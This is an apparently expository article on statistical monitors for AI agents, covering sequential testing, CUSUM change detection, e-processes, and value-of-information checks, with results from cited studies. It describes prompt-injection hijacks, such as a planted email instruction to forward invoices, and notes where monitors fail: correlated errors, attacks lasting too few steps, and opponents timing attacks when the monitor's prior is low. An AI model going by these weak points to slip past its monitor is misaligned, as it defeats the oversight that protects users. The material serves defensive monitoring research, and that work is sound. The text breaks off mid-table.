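Frazier and Yu, in *Sequential Hypothesis Testing under Stochastic Deadlines*, extended the result to deadlines whose timing is uncertain. They treated both kinds of mistake as equally bad and proved that the band never widens over time and eventually disappears if a deadline is certain to come. In their simulations, the boundaries moved closer together earlier when the deadline was more uncertain, so the best policy was to decide sooner and on weaker evidence.

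The proof requires that the chance of the deadline arriving in the next moment never falls while the decision-maker waits. A fixed deadline and many common distributions meet this condition, but a deadline that comes either very early or very late does not. The penalty for missing the deadline must also be at least half the penalty for a mistake. If it were smaller, the decision-maker might prefer to let time run out, and the band could widen.

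Frazier and Yu also assume that the deadline is independent of the evidence. This is reasonable for a held action that the user needs by noon, whether or not it is harmful, but less so for pass and watch, where the deadline is the damage and only harmful sessions have one. In that case, the absence of damage by action 20 is also evidence that the session is harmless, and the monitor should include it in the running sum.

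A single check can also take too long, for example when a reviewer does not reply. In *On Cost-Aware Sequential Hypothesis Testing with Random Costs and Action Cancellation*, Vershinin, Cohen and Gurewitz (2025) studied tests in which the decision-maker can cancel a check partway and get no result from it. If the decision-maker learns a check's cost only after the result arrives, being able to cancel does not change the expected total cost.

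### Repeated looks that share their mistakes

The most serious objection to sequential tests is that a monitor's observations are rarely independent. If a classifier misreads an unusual command, it will probably misread it again on a second check. The same mistake can also recur across different actions, as when a harmless security audit triggers repeated flags because every step resembles an attack.

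A standard formula gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If *n* readings all have a correlation of ρ with each other, their average is as precise as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent readings. Asking the same classifier ten times with a correlation of 0.5 is therefore worth 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8 independent looks. Asking it a thousand times would still be worth less than two.

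A monitor that ignores the correlation between looks becomes far too confident. In the extreme case, the classifier repeats its first answer on every look. Ten flags would then appear to have a combined likelihood ratio of 6^10, or about 60 million, although the true ratio is still 6. Every session flagged on the first look would reach the upper boundary after three looks, and every other session would reach the lower one after ten. Like a monitor that looked only once, this one would raise false alarms on 5% of harmless sessions and miss 70% of harmful ones, instead of the intended 1% and 5%.

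One reply is to model the dependence by having the monitor estimate how probable the second flag is given the first. If the correlation between flags is 0.5 in both kinds of session, a flag is followed by another 65% of the time in a harmful session and 52.5% of the time in a harmless one. The second flag then has a likelihood ratio of 1.24 instead of 6, and adds 0.21 to the sum instead of 1.79.

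Wald's limits on the error rates still hold if the monitor uses the correct likelihood ratio for the whole sequence of looks, because the proof requires nothing more. The optimality theorem no longer applies, however, and the test may not finish, because the sum can level off between the boundaries when looks are this strongly correlated. The monitor therefore needs a maximum number of looks and a rule for what to do when it reaches that limit. The operator also has to estimate the dependence between looks from labelled sessions, and harmful ones are scarce.

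The other reply is to use different sources of evidence. Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, worked out how to combine several language models on a question with two possible answers, such as whether an agent's action is safe enough to take. Each model has a price, an average response time and two accuracy rates, one for each possible correct answer. The system keeps a running sum of log likelihood ratios and chooses which model to query next and when to stop.

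The exact best policy can be very difficult to find, and in some cases it uses every available model. Li and colleagues proved that a much simpler policy comes close when the permitted error rate is very low. It uses at most two models, chosen because they are the most efficient at confirming the first and second answers respectively, given their price and delay. The system queries the model for the answer that currently looks more likely, and switches if the other answer becomes more likely.

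A model that almost never flags harmless actions is good for confirming harm, because each of its flags is strong evidence. A model that almost never misses harm is good for confirming safety, because the absence of a flag is strong evidence that the action is safe. The model with the best average accuracy may be good for neither. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two models have the same price and speed, but each gathers evidence five times as fast when the true answer is the one it specializes in. Using only one of them makes the penalty for waiting three times as large as using both if that penalty grows in proportion to the delay, and thirteen times as large if it grows with the square of the delay. These ratios are limits as the permitted error rate approaches zero.

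Li and colleagues also compared sequential questioning with a plan that fixes the number of questions to each model in advance. When each answer is only slightly informative and the permitted error rate is very low, the fixed plan costs four times as much. It must include enough questions to guard against a run of misleading answers, and the operator pays for all of them even if the first few answers are enough to decide. The earlier example, with 33 actions against 15, shows a smaller version of the same effect.

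Li and colleagues tested the two-model policy using 18 language models and a benchmark of 1,084 university-level mathematics problems. Each problem came with a proposed solution that the models had to judge correct or incorrect. The researchers measured each model's accuracy, price and speed, and used these figures to simulate long series of questions. When the penalty for waiting was linear and the permitted error rate was low, the policy cost only a few percent more than an approximately optimal policy using all 18 models.

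These results do not answer the objection about dependence. The theory assumes that each answer is independent of the earlier ones given the truth, even when the system queries the same model twice. The simulations also drew answers independently, so a model that was wrong about a solution the first time was no more likely to be wrong about it the second time. Real models often repeat their mistakes, and two models with similar training may share them. Before counting two models as independent checks, an operator would have to run both on the same labelled actions and measure how often they are wrong together.

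## Watching for behaviour that changes partway through a task

Suppose a user asks an agent to sort a mailbox. The agent does this for 29 actions, then opens an email containing a planted instruction to forward invoices to an outside address, and obeys it. By then, a sequential test using the weak flag from the earlier example has usually cleared the session and ended. Its verdict was correct for the first 29 actions but no longer holds.

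Removing the lower boundary, so that the monitor never clears anyone, does not solve the problem. The running sum falls by about 0.20 per harmless action, which puts it near −6 after 30 actions and near −60 after 300. Once the agent turns harmful, the sum rises by only 0.32 per action. Reaching an upper boundary of 6.9 would take about 40 harmful actions after 30 harmless ones, and more than 200 after 300 harmless ones. An agent that had behaved well for longer could therefore do more damage before the alarm.

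### The change point and the two quantities to trade off

Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. The observations follow one distribution up to an unknown moment, the change point, and another one afterwards. The monitor watches continuously and never issues a final "safe" verdict. Two quantities describe its performance:

- Detection delay is the number of actions between the change and the alarm.
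- The average run length to false alarm is the average number of actions before an alarm if the agent never turns harmful.

A higher boundary lengthens both the delay in detecting a real change and the average time between false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a stream whose average shifts at observation 500 by a tenth of a standard deviation, too little to see on a plot. With a boundary of 2, the detector raised the alarm 60 observations after the shift. A boundary of 1 would have detected the shift sooner but also caused a false alarm at observation 112.

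### Page's CUSUM

The detector in that illustration is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the British statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for industrial quality control. It keeps the running sum of log likelihood ratios but never lets it fall below zero:

*W*ₙ = max(0, *W*ₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ), starting from *W*₀ = 0

Here ℓₙ is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio for action *n*. The monitor raises an alarm when *W* reaches the boundary. Good behaviour can lower *W* to zero but no further. *W* also equals the largest sum of ℓ values over any run of actions ending now, so the monitor in effect tests every possible change point at once.

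If the monitor flags 30% of actions during harmful behaviour and 5% during harmless behaviour, each flag adds 1.79 to the score and each unflagged action subtracts 0.31. The next table shows an invented session in which the agent turns harmful at action 30 and the boundary is ln 1000, or 6.91.

| Actions | Flagged actions | *W* at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–11 | None | 0 |
| 12 | 12 | 1.79 |
| 13–29 | None | 0 |
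| 30–37 | 33, 37 | 2.67 |
| 38–44 | 40, 44 | 4.72 |
| 45–50 | 47, 50 | 7.09 (alarm) |

Six unflagged actions cancel the stray flag at action 12. An alarm requires several flags close together, such as four in a row, five within 11 actions or six within 18.

The alarm in the table comes on the twenty-first harmful action, which is a typical delay. Dividing the boundary by the average rise per harmful action gives 6.91 / 0.32, or about 21. Overshoot lengthens the delay slightly, but here the floor at zero shortens it by nearly the same amount.

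The boundary of ln 1000 also guarantees an average run length of at least 1,000 actions. We can think of the monitor as starting a new test at every action, each with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm. On average, at least 1,000 tests must start before one does. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, describes how he used such one-sided tests to analyse CUSUM.

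The guarantee is cautious, since an exact calculation for this flag gives an average run length of about 11,000 actions. An operator who knew both flag rates could lower the boundary to 4.5, which would reduce the average run length to about 1,000 actions and the delay to about 14.

### The shortest worst-case delay

The delay depends on when the change comes and on what the monitor saw beforehand. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, therefore judged each method by its worst-case average delay, which is the average for the change point and history that make detection slowest. For CUSUM, the worst case is a change when *W* is zero, so the 21 actions above are already a worst-case average.

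Lorden proved that CUSUM is asymptotically optimal. As the required run length grows, the ratio of its worst-case delay to the shortest possible one approaches 1. Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, showed that CUSUM is also exactly optimal, meaning that for any required run length, no other method has a shorter worst-case delay. Xie and colleagues point out that this exact result needs a slight change to how the floor works.

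The delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length. Tightening the guarantee from one false alarm per 1,000 actions to one per million doubles the delay, from about 21 actions to about 43. The strength of the evidence has a much larger effect. The strong signs in the earlier single-look example, which appeared in 60% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, would cut the delay to three or four actions at the original boundary.

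Both theorems assume that the two distributions are known, observations are independent, and the change is permanent. If harmful behaviour raised the flag rate only to 10%, a CUSUM built for 30% would still drift downwards after the change and take roughly 400 actions to raise an alarm. *Many Steps into One* (2026) analyses this kind of mismatch, in which a detector may miss the change almost every time. Corll also found in *Amplify, Don't Create* (2026) that accumulating scores can strengthen a signal that individual scores already carry, but cannot create one.

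### Using a prior on when the change comes

Lorden's approach makes no assumption about when the change is likely, but the Bayesian version that Albert Shiryaev solved in 1963 gives each action the same small probability, ρ, of being the one at which the behaviour changes. The solution, as Karunamuni and Zhang summarise it in *Empirical Bayes Detection of a Change in Distribution*, is to stop as soon as the probability that the change has already happened exceeds a fixed level. This rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm.

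After each action, the monitor updates the odds that the agent has turned harmful:

new odds = (old odds + ρ) / (1 − ρ) × likelihood ratio

Suppose the chance ρ that a session turns harmful at any given action is 1 in 50,000, so that about 1 in 1,000 sessions of 50 actions turns harmful. During a long stretch without flags, the odds that the session has turned harmful settle near 1 to 18,000. One flag raises them to about 1 to 2,200, a second in a row to 1 to 350, and a third to 1 to 58. If allowing a harmful action is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one, a monitor that had to decide now would block after the third flag. If ρ were 1 in 1,000, it would block after the first.

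CUSUM ignores this difference because its boundary controls false alarms without accounting for how often agents turn harmful. This is useful when nobody knows ρ but wastes any good information about it. The risk is also unlikely to be the same at every action. *AgentDrift* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) presents 12,536 synthetic agent runs, in which planted instructions arrived most often when the agent read a web page or an email. A monitor could use a higher ρ just after such a read, but an opponent who knows the prior could attack when ρ is low.

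A related method, the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, does not require choosing ρ. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes it as the limit of Shiryaev's rule as ρ approaches zero. The procedure adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible change points, while CUSUM keeps only the largest. Neither method is always faster. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites an analysis in which CUSUM did better for changes at the very start and Shiryaev-Roberts did better for late ones.

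### Betting against the hypothesis that all is well

Operators rarely know how often an agent under attack will trigger a flag. They may only have enough data from harmless sessions to say that at most 5% of harmless actions are flagged. An e-process lets the monitor accumulate evidence using only that upper bound.

Imagine that the monitor starts with 1 unit of money and can bet before each action. A ticket costs 1 and pays 20 if the next action is flagged. If nothing is wrong, the chance of a flag is at most 5%, so a ticket pays back no more than its price on average. No betting strategy makes money on average in that case, whenever the monitor decides to stop. A large profit is therefore evidence that something is wrong.

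The monitor's wealth is an e-process, which is any quantity that never goes negative and whose expected value is at most 1 at every possible stopping time if the hypothesis is true. If the monitor spends a tenth of its wealth on tickets each time, an unflagged action multiplies its wealth by 0.9 and a flag multiplies it by 2.9. If it spends 26%, the multipliers are about 0.74 and 6, which are the likelihood ratios for the 5% and 30% flag rates, so the likelihood ratio is one betting strategy among many.

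Ville's inequality, named after the mathematician Jean Ville, limits how often a lucky streak can mislead the monitor:

P(wealth ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α, if all is well

For α = 1%, a harmless session has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching a wealth of 100. If the chance were higher, a gambler who started with 1 and stopped at 100 would have an expected wealth above 1, which is impossible when every bet is fair or worse.

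The inequality covers the whole session, so the monitor can check its wealth after every action and stop at any point without raising the false-alarm rate above 1%. Separate tests on each action lack this guarantee because their false alarms add up over a session. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) applies an e-process to the scores that a verifier gives an agent's steps, but it classifies a whole run as successful or unsuccessful and does not include a change point.

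The flags need not be independent, but the chance of a false flag must stay at or below 5% at every action, given everything that came before. In the earlier example of a harmless security audit, one false flag pushes the chance of the next well above 5%, so the tickets are priced too low. The monitor's winnings would then tend to grow even though the session is harmless, and Ville's inequality would no longer limit the risk of a false alarm.

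### What e-processes give up in speed

Sadhuka and colleagues note that when the hypothesis is false and the monitor knows both distributions, the likelihood ratio grows faster on average than the e-process from any other way of betting. With a true flag rate of 30%, a monitor that bets 26% of its wealth each time needs roughly 14 actions to grow that wealth to 100, while one that bets 10% needs about 19.

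A change partway through is a bigger problem, because the monitor loses money while the agent's actions are harmless. If the monitor spent 10% of its money on each action, it would typically have less than a millionth of a unit left after 300 harmless actions. It would then need about 76 harmful actions to reach 100 units, four times as many as if the agent had been harmful from the start.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new e-process at every action. The monitor receives a fresh unit each time and bets it along with whatever it already has. Its total wealth, *M*, follows

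*M*ₙ = *L*ₙ × (*M*ₙ₋₁ + 1), starting from *M*₀ = 0,

where *L*ₙ is the multiplier from the latest bet. However much the old money has shrunk, there is always new money to bet after the change. Keeping only the largest of the separate e-processes, instead of their sum, gives a version of CUSUM. With likelihood ratios as the multipliers, it is exactly Page's recursion.

Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when *M* reaches 1,000. The monitor receives one unit per action, and if the behaviour stays harmless, its expected wealth at any stopping time cannot exceed the expected number of units it has received. It has at least 1,000 units at the alarm, so it must have received at least 1,000 on average by then. The average run length before a false alarm is therefore at least 1,000 actions, even if the harmless distribution is partly unknown or varies over time. Shin and colleagues recommend the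 sum over the maximum because, at the same boundary, the sum never raises the alarm later than the maximum does.

The monitor can also hedge over how much to bet by dividing each new unit equally among five betting strategies. Its total is then always at least a fifth of what the best strategy would have earned with the whole unit, so it reaches 1,000 no later than the best strategy alone would reach 5,000. If the best strategy is the likelihood ratio for a 30% flag rate, the delay grows from about 21 actions to about 26.

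A guarantee on average run length can still allow frequent false alarms in short sessions. A detector that raised an alarm on the first action in half of all harmless sessions, and on action 1,999 in the other half, would have an average run length of 1,000. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that e-detectors can't behave this way. With a boundary of 1,000, the chance of a false alarm within the first *t* actions is at most *t*/1,000, or 5% for a 50-action session.

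An operator may prefer to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, as an e-process does. Shin and colleagues explain that this is possible if the starting values of all the e-processes add up to no more than 1, so each new one starts with only a small share. The detection delay then grows with the logarithm of the time before the change, so the monitor takes longer to catch a change in an agent that has been running for a long time.

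### How much time an agent leaves

A delay of 21 actions is acceptable when the harm builds slowly. Suppose an agent starts leaking customer records at action 30 and would cause a total loss of 100, spread evenly over the next 200 actions. An alarm after 21 of those actions limits the loss to about 10. But if the whole loss comes from deleting a database on the fifth harmful action, CUSUM with the boundary at ln 1000 raises an alarm in time in only about 1.4% of cases, even if the monitor can stop that action before it runs. Lowering the boundary to 4.5 increases that share to about 16%.

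Hijacked agents may act quickly. In one of Pinjari and Saint-Germain's examples, a user asks a banking agent about a loan, and a fee lookup returns a fake policy telling the agent to send sensitive information to an outside address. The agent's next action registers that address as a payment beneficiary. Attacked runs in the collection average 2.23 hijacked steps. The weak flag must fire at least four times to reach ln 1000 from zero, so it would miss most of these attacks. But Pinjari and Saint-Germain asked the model that generated the runs for only 3 to 8 steps each, so the collection is poor evidence of how long real attacks last.

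*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) measured how much the time available for detection matters. The monitor learned what healthy runs look like and used CUSUM to add up how unexpected each new step was. Dubey compared it with a simpler score that had no memory, using 1,002 runs with injected failures. CUSUM's detection rate was 9 percentage points higher when at most three steps remained after the failure began, and 40 points higher when at least nine remained. The two monitors also scored individual steps differently, so accumulation may not explain the whole gap.

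In a dataset from another research group, 61% of 771 failures ended within three steps of their onset, and neither monitor detected any of those. Only 7% continued for nine steps or more. Of those, the CUSUM monitor caught 51% and the simpler score caught 17%. The failures were mostly ordinary ones rather than attacks. Dubey also found that a monitor calibrated on one model raised false alarms on 75% of another model's healthy runs, so an operator would have to recalibrate it after changing the agent.

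When time is short, improving each score may help more than accumulating scores. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) studied how quickly a detector notices that a language model has started making things up. At the same average run length, a better score for each token (a word or part of a word) cut the delay by 12.9 tokens, and accumulating scores with CUSUM cut it by a further 4.5. *DriftNet* (2026) trains a model on whole runs to read the log and label each step. The model correctly located the planted instruction in 98.7% of attacked runs. These labels can show an operator which steps to undo, but they come too late to prevent a deletion that has already happened.

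*Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) warns that the standard measure of detection delay may not suit short-lived changes when failing to detect them before they end would do too much harm. For a single destructive command, the useful measure is the chance of an alarm on that action. Xie and colleagues report that, for a given false-alarm rate, the best method by this measure is a Shewhart chart, which applies a threshold to the latest observation alone.

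A monitor can use both kinds of evidence by tracking the odds that the agent has turned harmful and comparing them with a threshold that depends on the next action. In the example with ρ at 1 in 50,000, two flags in a row raised the odds to 1 to 350. Those odds are too low to block an action whose misuse would be 100 times as bad as a false alarm. But if the next action is a deletion that a harmful agent would misuse, and that misuse would be 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 to 1,000 and the monitor should block the deletion without waiting for a third flag.

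## Paying for a check only when it could change the decision

A monitor can gather more evidence itself instead of waiting for the agent's later actions. Before an agent deletes a branch, for example, the monitor can look up whether the work exists elsewhere, have a stronger model read the transcript, or ask the user. Each check takes time, money or someone's attention while the action is on hold. The monitor can weigh these against the loss it expects the check to avoid, and run the check only if that loss is larger.

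Decision theorists call that avoided loss the value of information. Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer analysed the value of taking a sample in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) is the usual reference for the idea that information is valuable only if it could change a decision.

### What a check is worth

Suppose the probability of harm is 2% and a check is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless actions. The losses are again 100 for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. The next table splits the expected loss of each decision by the check's possible results.

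| Decision | Check reports "harmless" | Check reports "harmful" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 0.200 | 1.800 | 2.000 |
| Block | 0.882 | 0.098 | 0.980 |

The top left entry, for example, covers harmful actions that the check wrongly clears. Their probability is 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002, and allowing one causes a loss of 100, so the entry is 0.002 × 100 = 0.2.

Without the check, the monitor has to pick one row. It blocks, with an expected loss of 0.98. With the check, it can pick the smaller entry in each column, so it allows the action after "harmless" and blocks it after "harmful". This lowers the expected loss by 0.682, to 0.2 + 0.098 = 0.298. The monitor should run the check if the combined loss from the delay and from the compute or reviewer's time, measured on the same scale as the other losses, is less than 0.682.

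The value depends heavily on how likely harm was to begin with:

| Probability of harm | Loss if deciding now | Loss with the check | Value of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.100 (allow) | 0.100 | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.500 (allow) | 0.150 | 0.350 |
| 1% | 0.990 (block) | 0.199 | 0.791 |
| 2% | 0.980 (block) | 0.298 | 0.682 |
| 5% | 0.950 (block) | 0.595 | 0.355 |
| 10% | 0.900 (block) | 0.900 | 0 |

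A report of harm multiplies the odds of harm by 9, and a report of no harm divides them by 9. The monitor blocks an action when the odds are above 1 to 100. If the probability of harm is below about 0.11%, the odds stay under that threshold even after a report of harm, so the monitor allows the action either way. If the probability is above about 8.3%, the odds stay over the threshold even after a report of no harm, so the monitor blocks the action either way. The check is useless in both ranges, even at 50%, where uncertainty about harm is greatest. It is most useful near 1%, where the action is 99% likely to be harmless but allowing and blocking are almost equally good.

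A penalty for running the check narrows the range further. With a penalty of 0.05, the check is worth running between 0.17% and 7.8%, and with a penalty of 0.5, only between 0.67% and 3.7%. If the penalty is above about 0.79, the check is never worth running.

The value of a check therefore depends on more than its accuracy. Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, show this for monitors that decide when an agent should abandon an attempt and start again. In their calculation, a monitor that is right 90% of the time can lower the success rate by 5 percentage points or raise it by 35, depending only on how likely the fresh attempt is to succeed. They also found that, in real runs on a small set of software issues, one apparent gain of 2.3 points came from a single failed attempt, and restarting lost 42.3 points with a second model.

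### Why free evidence doesn't hurt on average

A lone decision-maker can't expect to do worse by running a check that uses no time or other resources. This follows from the first table, where picking the smaller entry in each column can never give a larger total than picking the same row throughout. The totals are equal only if one row is at least as good as the other in every column.

The statistician I. J. Good published this theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why we should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Janina Hosiasson made a closely related argument in 1931.

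David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments shows that one source of evidence is at least as good as another for every possible set of losses exactly when the other is equivalent to a degraded copy of the first. Jain and Vedam apply this idea to a choice between two actions, where condensing the evidence does damage only if it merges cases that call for different decisions. A reviewer's summary can therefore leave out most of a long transcript, as long as it keeps whatever separates the actions to block from those to allow.

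Schwarz argues in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theorem is false if stated without its conditions. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, points out one of them, that the experiment must not affect what it is meant to test. He illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check. A monitor would make the same mistake if it ran a script on the real files to see whether the script deletes anything.

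Pruss (2026) gives a less extreme case, in which starting a car to test it uses gasoline and makes a bet on the car less favourable. The condition is that a choice's payoff in each possible situation must stay the same, though its average payoff may well change. For example, a bet on heads that pays a dollar is worth 50 cents if you choose it without seeing the coin, but a dollar if you choose it after seeing heads.

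Skyrms also notes that decision-makers must expect to interpret the result correctly and act on it. The restriction to a lone decision-maker matters too, because an opponent who knows which actions the monitor checks can adapt.

*Sequential Decisions*, a set of lecture slides, sums up the theorem as advice never to decide today if you would learn something by waiting until tomorrow. This advice doesn't work for most monitors, because even a fast check adds some delay and a human check adds a lot.

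### Chow's rule

The simplest rule for deferring comes from work on machines that read printed characters. In 1957, C. K. Chow proposed that such a machine should leave a character unclassified, and pass it on for other handling, if the probability that its best guess was correct fell below a threshold. The threshold depends on how bad a deferral is compared with an error.

An action monitor can use the same idea with unequal losses. Let *d* be a fixed loss for sending an action to a reviewer. Allowing has an expected loss of 100*p* and blocking has one of 1 − *p*, so the monitor should defer when *d* is smaller than both:

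*d* / 100 < *p* < 1 − *d*

If *d* is 0.2, the monitor defers whenever the probability of harm is between 0.2% and 80%. The 90% check from the earlier example, which also adds a loss of 0.2, is worth running only between 0.33% and 6.4%. The ranges differ because a fixed loss for deferral implies that the reviewer is always right. Chow's rule would send an action with a 50% probability of harm for review, but if a reviewer who is right 90% of the time cleared it, the remaining risk would be 10%, still ten times too high to allow it.

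Chow (1970) showed in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rate alone. This is useful for monitors because labelled harmful actions are scarce. Suppose an operator lowers the limit for allowing actions from 0.5% to 0.4%, and this sends another 1,000 actions to the reviewer. Each had an estimated risk between 0.4% and 0.5%, so four or five of them should be harmful. Repeating the calculation for lower limits, down to zero, gives the expected number of harmful actions among those the monitor still allows. The method works only if the risk estimates are accurate.

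Microsoft's *The Agentic Gatekeeper* (2026) describes a current system with the same structure. It uses Decision-1, a model that assigns probabilities to the answers to multiple-choice questions and writes no text. Before an agent acts, the gatekeeper sends the model the user's task, what the agent has read and the proposed action. In one example, the user asks for a refund on a $45 item and the agent proposes to refund $450. The model answers five questions, including whether the action is within the task, whether it is destructive and whether it stems from a planted instruction. Ordinary code then applies thresholds to the probabilities and allows the action, refers it to a person or blocks it.

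A call to Decision-1 typically takes about 85 milliseconds, and at $0.042 per million input tokens, checking a 500-token request costs about two thousandths of a cent. At that price it makes sense to run it on every action, and only consulting the person needs to be weighed against its cost. Microsoft also reports that paraphrasing or reordering the answer options never changed the model's answer, though this stability doesn't show that the answers are correct.

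### Why the stakes matter as much as the evidence

This example has used a loss of 100 for every miss, but the loss varies between real actions. In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study agents that keep memories between sessions and may act on outdated ones. Suppose an agent saved a customer's shipping address sixty days ago. The address may be good enough for sending routine printed documents, but not for sending something valuable. The evidence about the address is the same in both cases, so a score based on the memory alone would be the same too.

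Wang and colleagues' system, AMV-GUARD, sits between the agent and its tools and examines actions that change something. It can let the action proceed, verify a memory the action depends on, or abstain. They prove that, with everything else fixed, raising the loss from acting on a wrong memory can shift the best choice from proceeding to verifying, and then to abstaining without verifying.

Suppose the memory has a 2% chance of being wrong, abstaining has a loss of 1, and the only check is right 90% of the time and has a price of 0.05. Their formulas then give these limits:

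| Loss from acting on a wrong memory | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 9 | Proceed |
| About 9 to 417 | Verify |
| Above about 417 | Abstain without verifying |

Their model penalizes abstaining even if the memory was wrong, whereas the running example assigns no penalty to blocking a harmful action. This difference has little effect at a 2% risk.

The agent should skip the check when the stakes are highest. Even if the check confirms the memory, there is still about a 1 in 442 chance that the memory is wrong. If acting on a wrong memory is more than 442 times as bad as abstaining, that risk is too high, and the agent would abstain whatever the result. Because the check also uses resources, the threshold for skipping it is slightly lower, at 417 times.

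This applies only to checks that can be wrong. A perfect check is worth running at any stakes if running it adds a loss of less than 0.98, the expected loss from abstaining when the memory was right. The proof also covers only one check. Two independent checks that both confirmed the memory would reduce the risk to about 1 in 4,000, and acting could then make sense at stakes almost ten times higher. For a very destructive action, the monitor often needs a better check and should refuse if it has none.

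### Scoring a check before running it

Wang and colleagues show that scoring a check by how much it is expected to reduce the risk of the proposed action can never favour checking. At the earlier 2% risk, allowing the action has an expected loss of 2. A 90% check has an 11.6% chance of reporting harm, which raises that loss to 15.5, and an 88.4% chance of reporting no harm, which lowers it to 0.23. The average is 0.116 × 15.5 + 0.884 × 0.23, which is still 2.

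A check is useful because the monitor can choose differently after a bad result. Averaged over the possible results, the check doesn't change the estimated danger of the action. A monitor that leaves out the benefit of choosing differently therefore counts only the resources a check uses, and never runs one.

AMV-GUARD instead compares the loss from its best decision now with the expected loss from its best decision after the check, plus the loss from running the check. This one-step lookahead produces the values in the second table above. It can miss checks that are useful only in combination. At a 10% probability of harm, a single 90% accurate check has no value because the monitor would still block the action after a clean report, which leaves the odds of harm at 1 to 81. Two clean reports would lower the odds to 1 to 729, which is low enough to allow the action.

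If the two checks make independent mistakes, the monitor can run one and then run the other only if the first finds no harm. This lowers the expected loss from 0.90 to 0.27, not counting any loss from running the checks themselves. The monitor runs 1.82 checks on average, so the plan is worthwhile if each check adds less than about 0.35 to the loss.

AMV-GUARD therefore looks two steps ahead whenever no single check seems worthwhile. On Wang and colleagues' development data, the gate with one-step lookahead alone avoided harm mostly by holding actions back, and it let through only 17% of the safe ones. Adding the second step raised that share to 100%, still with no harmful actions let through, and the average spent on checks rose from 0.06 to 1.21 units.

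### Results for AMV-GUARD

Wang and colleagues tested the system in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change device settings. After an agent stored facts in memory, the researchers altered the environment, for example by changing a fact the next action depended on, changing an irrelevant one, or making a check noisy or unavailable. They recorded the first consequential action the agent proposed in each case and gave every policy the same recorded actions. The main test had 640 cases, repeated with three random seeds.

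| Policy | Harmful actions that went ahead | Average spent on checks | Cases where an approved action ran | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always proceed | 66.7% | 0 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Run every check | 23.7% | 1.98 | 62.7% | 74.6% |
| Choose checks in advance | 0% | 1.84 | 38.8% | 72.3% |
| AMV-GUARD | 0% | 1.22 | 44.2% | 73.9% |

AMV-GUARD spent 33.9% less than a version that had the same information but did not revise its choice of checks after a result. Running every check cost more and was less safe, because that policy proceeded without accounting for the remaining risk. AMV-GUARD proceeds only if acting has a lower expected loss than abstaining and the probability of serious harm is at most 5%.

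Two thirds of the proposed actions in the test were harmful, so a gate that let through all the safe actions and nothing else would have scored 33%. With AMV-GUARD, an approved action ran in 44% of cases. These included all the safe actions, and the rest were actions that the agent revised after feedback from the gate on what was wrong. Another 32% of cases ended without an action after such feedback, and in the remaining 24% the gate abstained. With so many harmful proposals, the test doesn't show how often the gate would interrupt an agent whose actions are nearly all harmless.

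The 0% figure also leaves out cases where the agent misunderstood the task or chose the wrong action, errors that checking a memory would not fix. With those cases included, 7.0% of runs ended in harm. The gate also used each check's true reliability, which an operator would normally have to estimate.

The savings held for two other models, at 42.3% and 58.9%. With the second of these, however, the gate completed 70.2% of tasks, compared with 74.8% for the version that chose its checks in advance, and slightly more runs ended in harm.

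A separate experiment kept the actions and evidence the same and changed only the losses. AMV-GUARD ran checks in none of the low-loss cases, 16% of the medium ones and 63% of the high ones. At high losses it let no harmful actions through, while a version that ignored the stakes let them through in 64% of cases. At medium losses both versions let them through in 64% of cases. AMV-GUARD prevents harm only when the operator's loss figures make prevention worthwhile, so setting those figures too low can let harmful actions through.

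The results were weaker in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Wang and colleagues used 100 tasks, each with accurate and with outdated memories, and transferred only the part of the system that decides when to check and stop. This version spent 21.3% less than the one with a fixed choice of checks. Harmful actions went ahead in 7.9% of cases, against 8.4% with the fixed choice and 19% with no gate. Approved actions ran in 57% of cases, and the agent completed 28% of its tasks, against 30.5% with the fixed choice and 35.5% with no gate. With so few tasks, the differences between the two gated versions could be due to chance. Running every check reduced harmful actions to 6.3%, but the agent completed only 11% of its tasks.

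### Choosing which check to run

A monitor often has several checks available, and the one that uses the fewest resources may not be the best choice. Some of the ToolSandbox cases offered a check that was right 70% of the time for 1 unit and a perfect one for 3 units. If an action has a 2% chance of harm, and the loss is 100 for allowing a harmful action and 1 for blocking a safe one, the 70% check reduces the expected loss by only 0.086 and the perfect one by 0.98. If each unit adds a loss of 0.1, the 70% check adds more loss than it removes, while the perfect one leaves a net gain of 0.68.

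The kind of mistake a check makes matters as well. Compare a sensitive check, which misses 1% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, with a specific check, which misses 30% and wrongly flags 1%:

| Probability of harm | Decision without a check | Value of the sensitive check | Value of the specific check |
|---|---|---|---|
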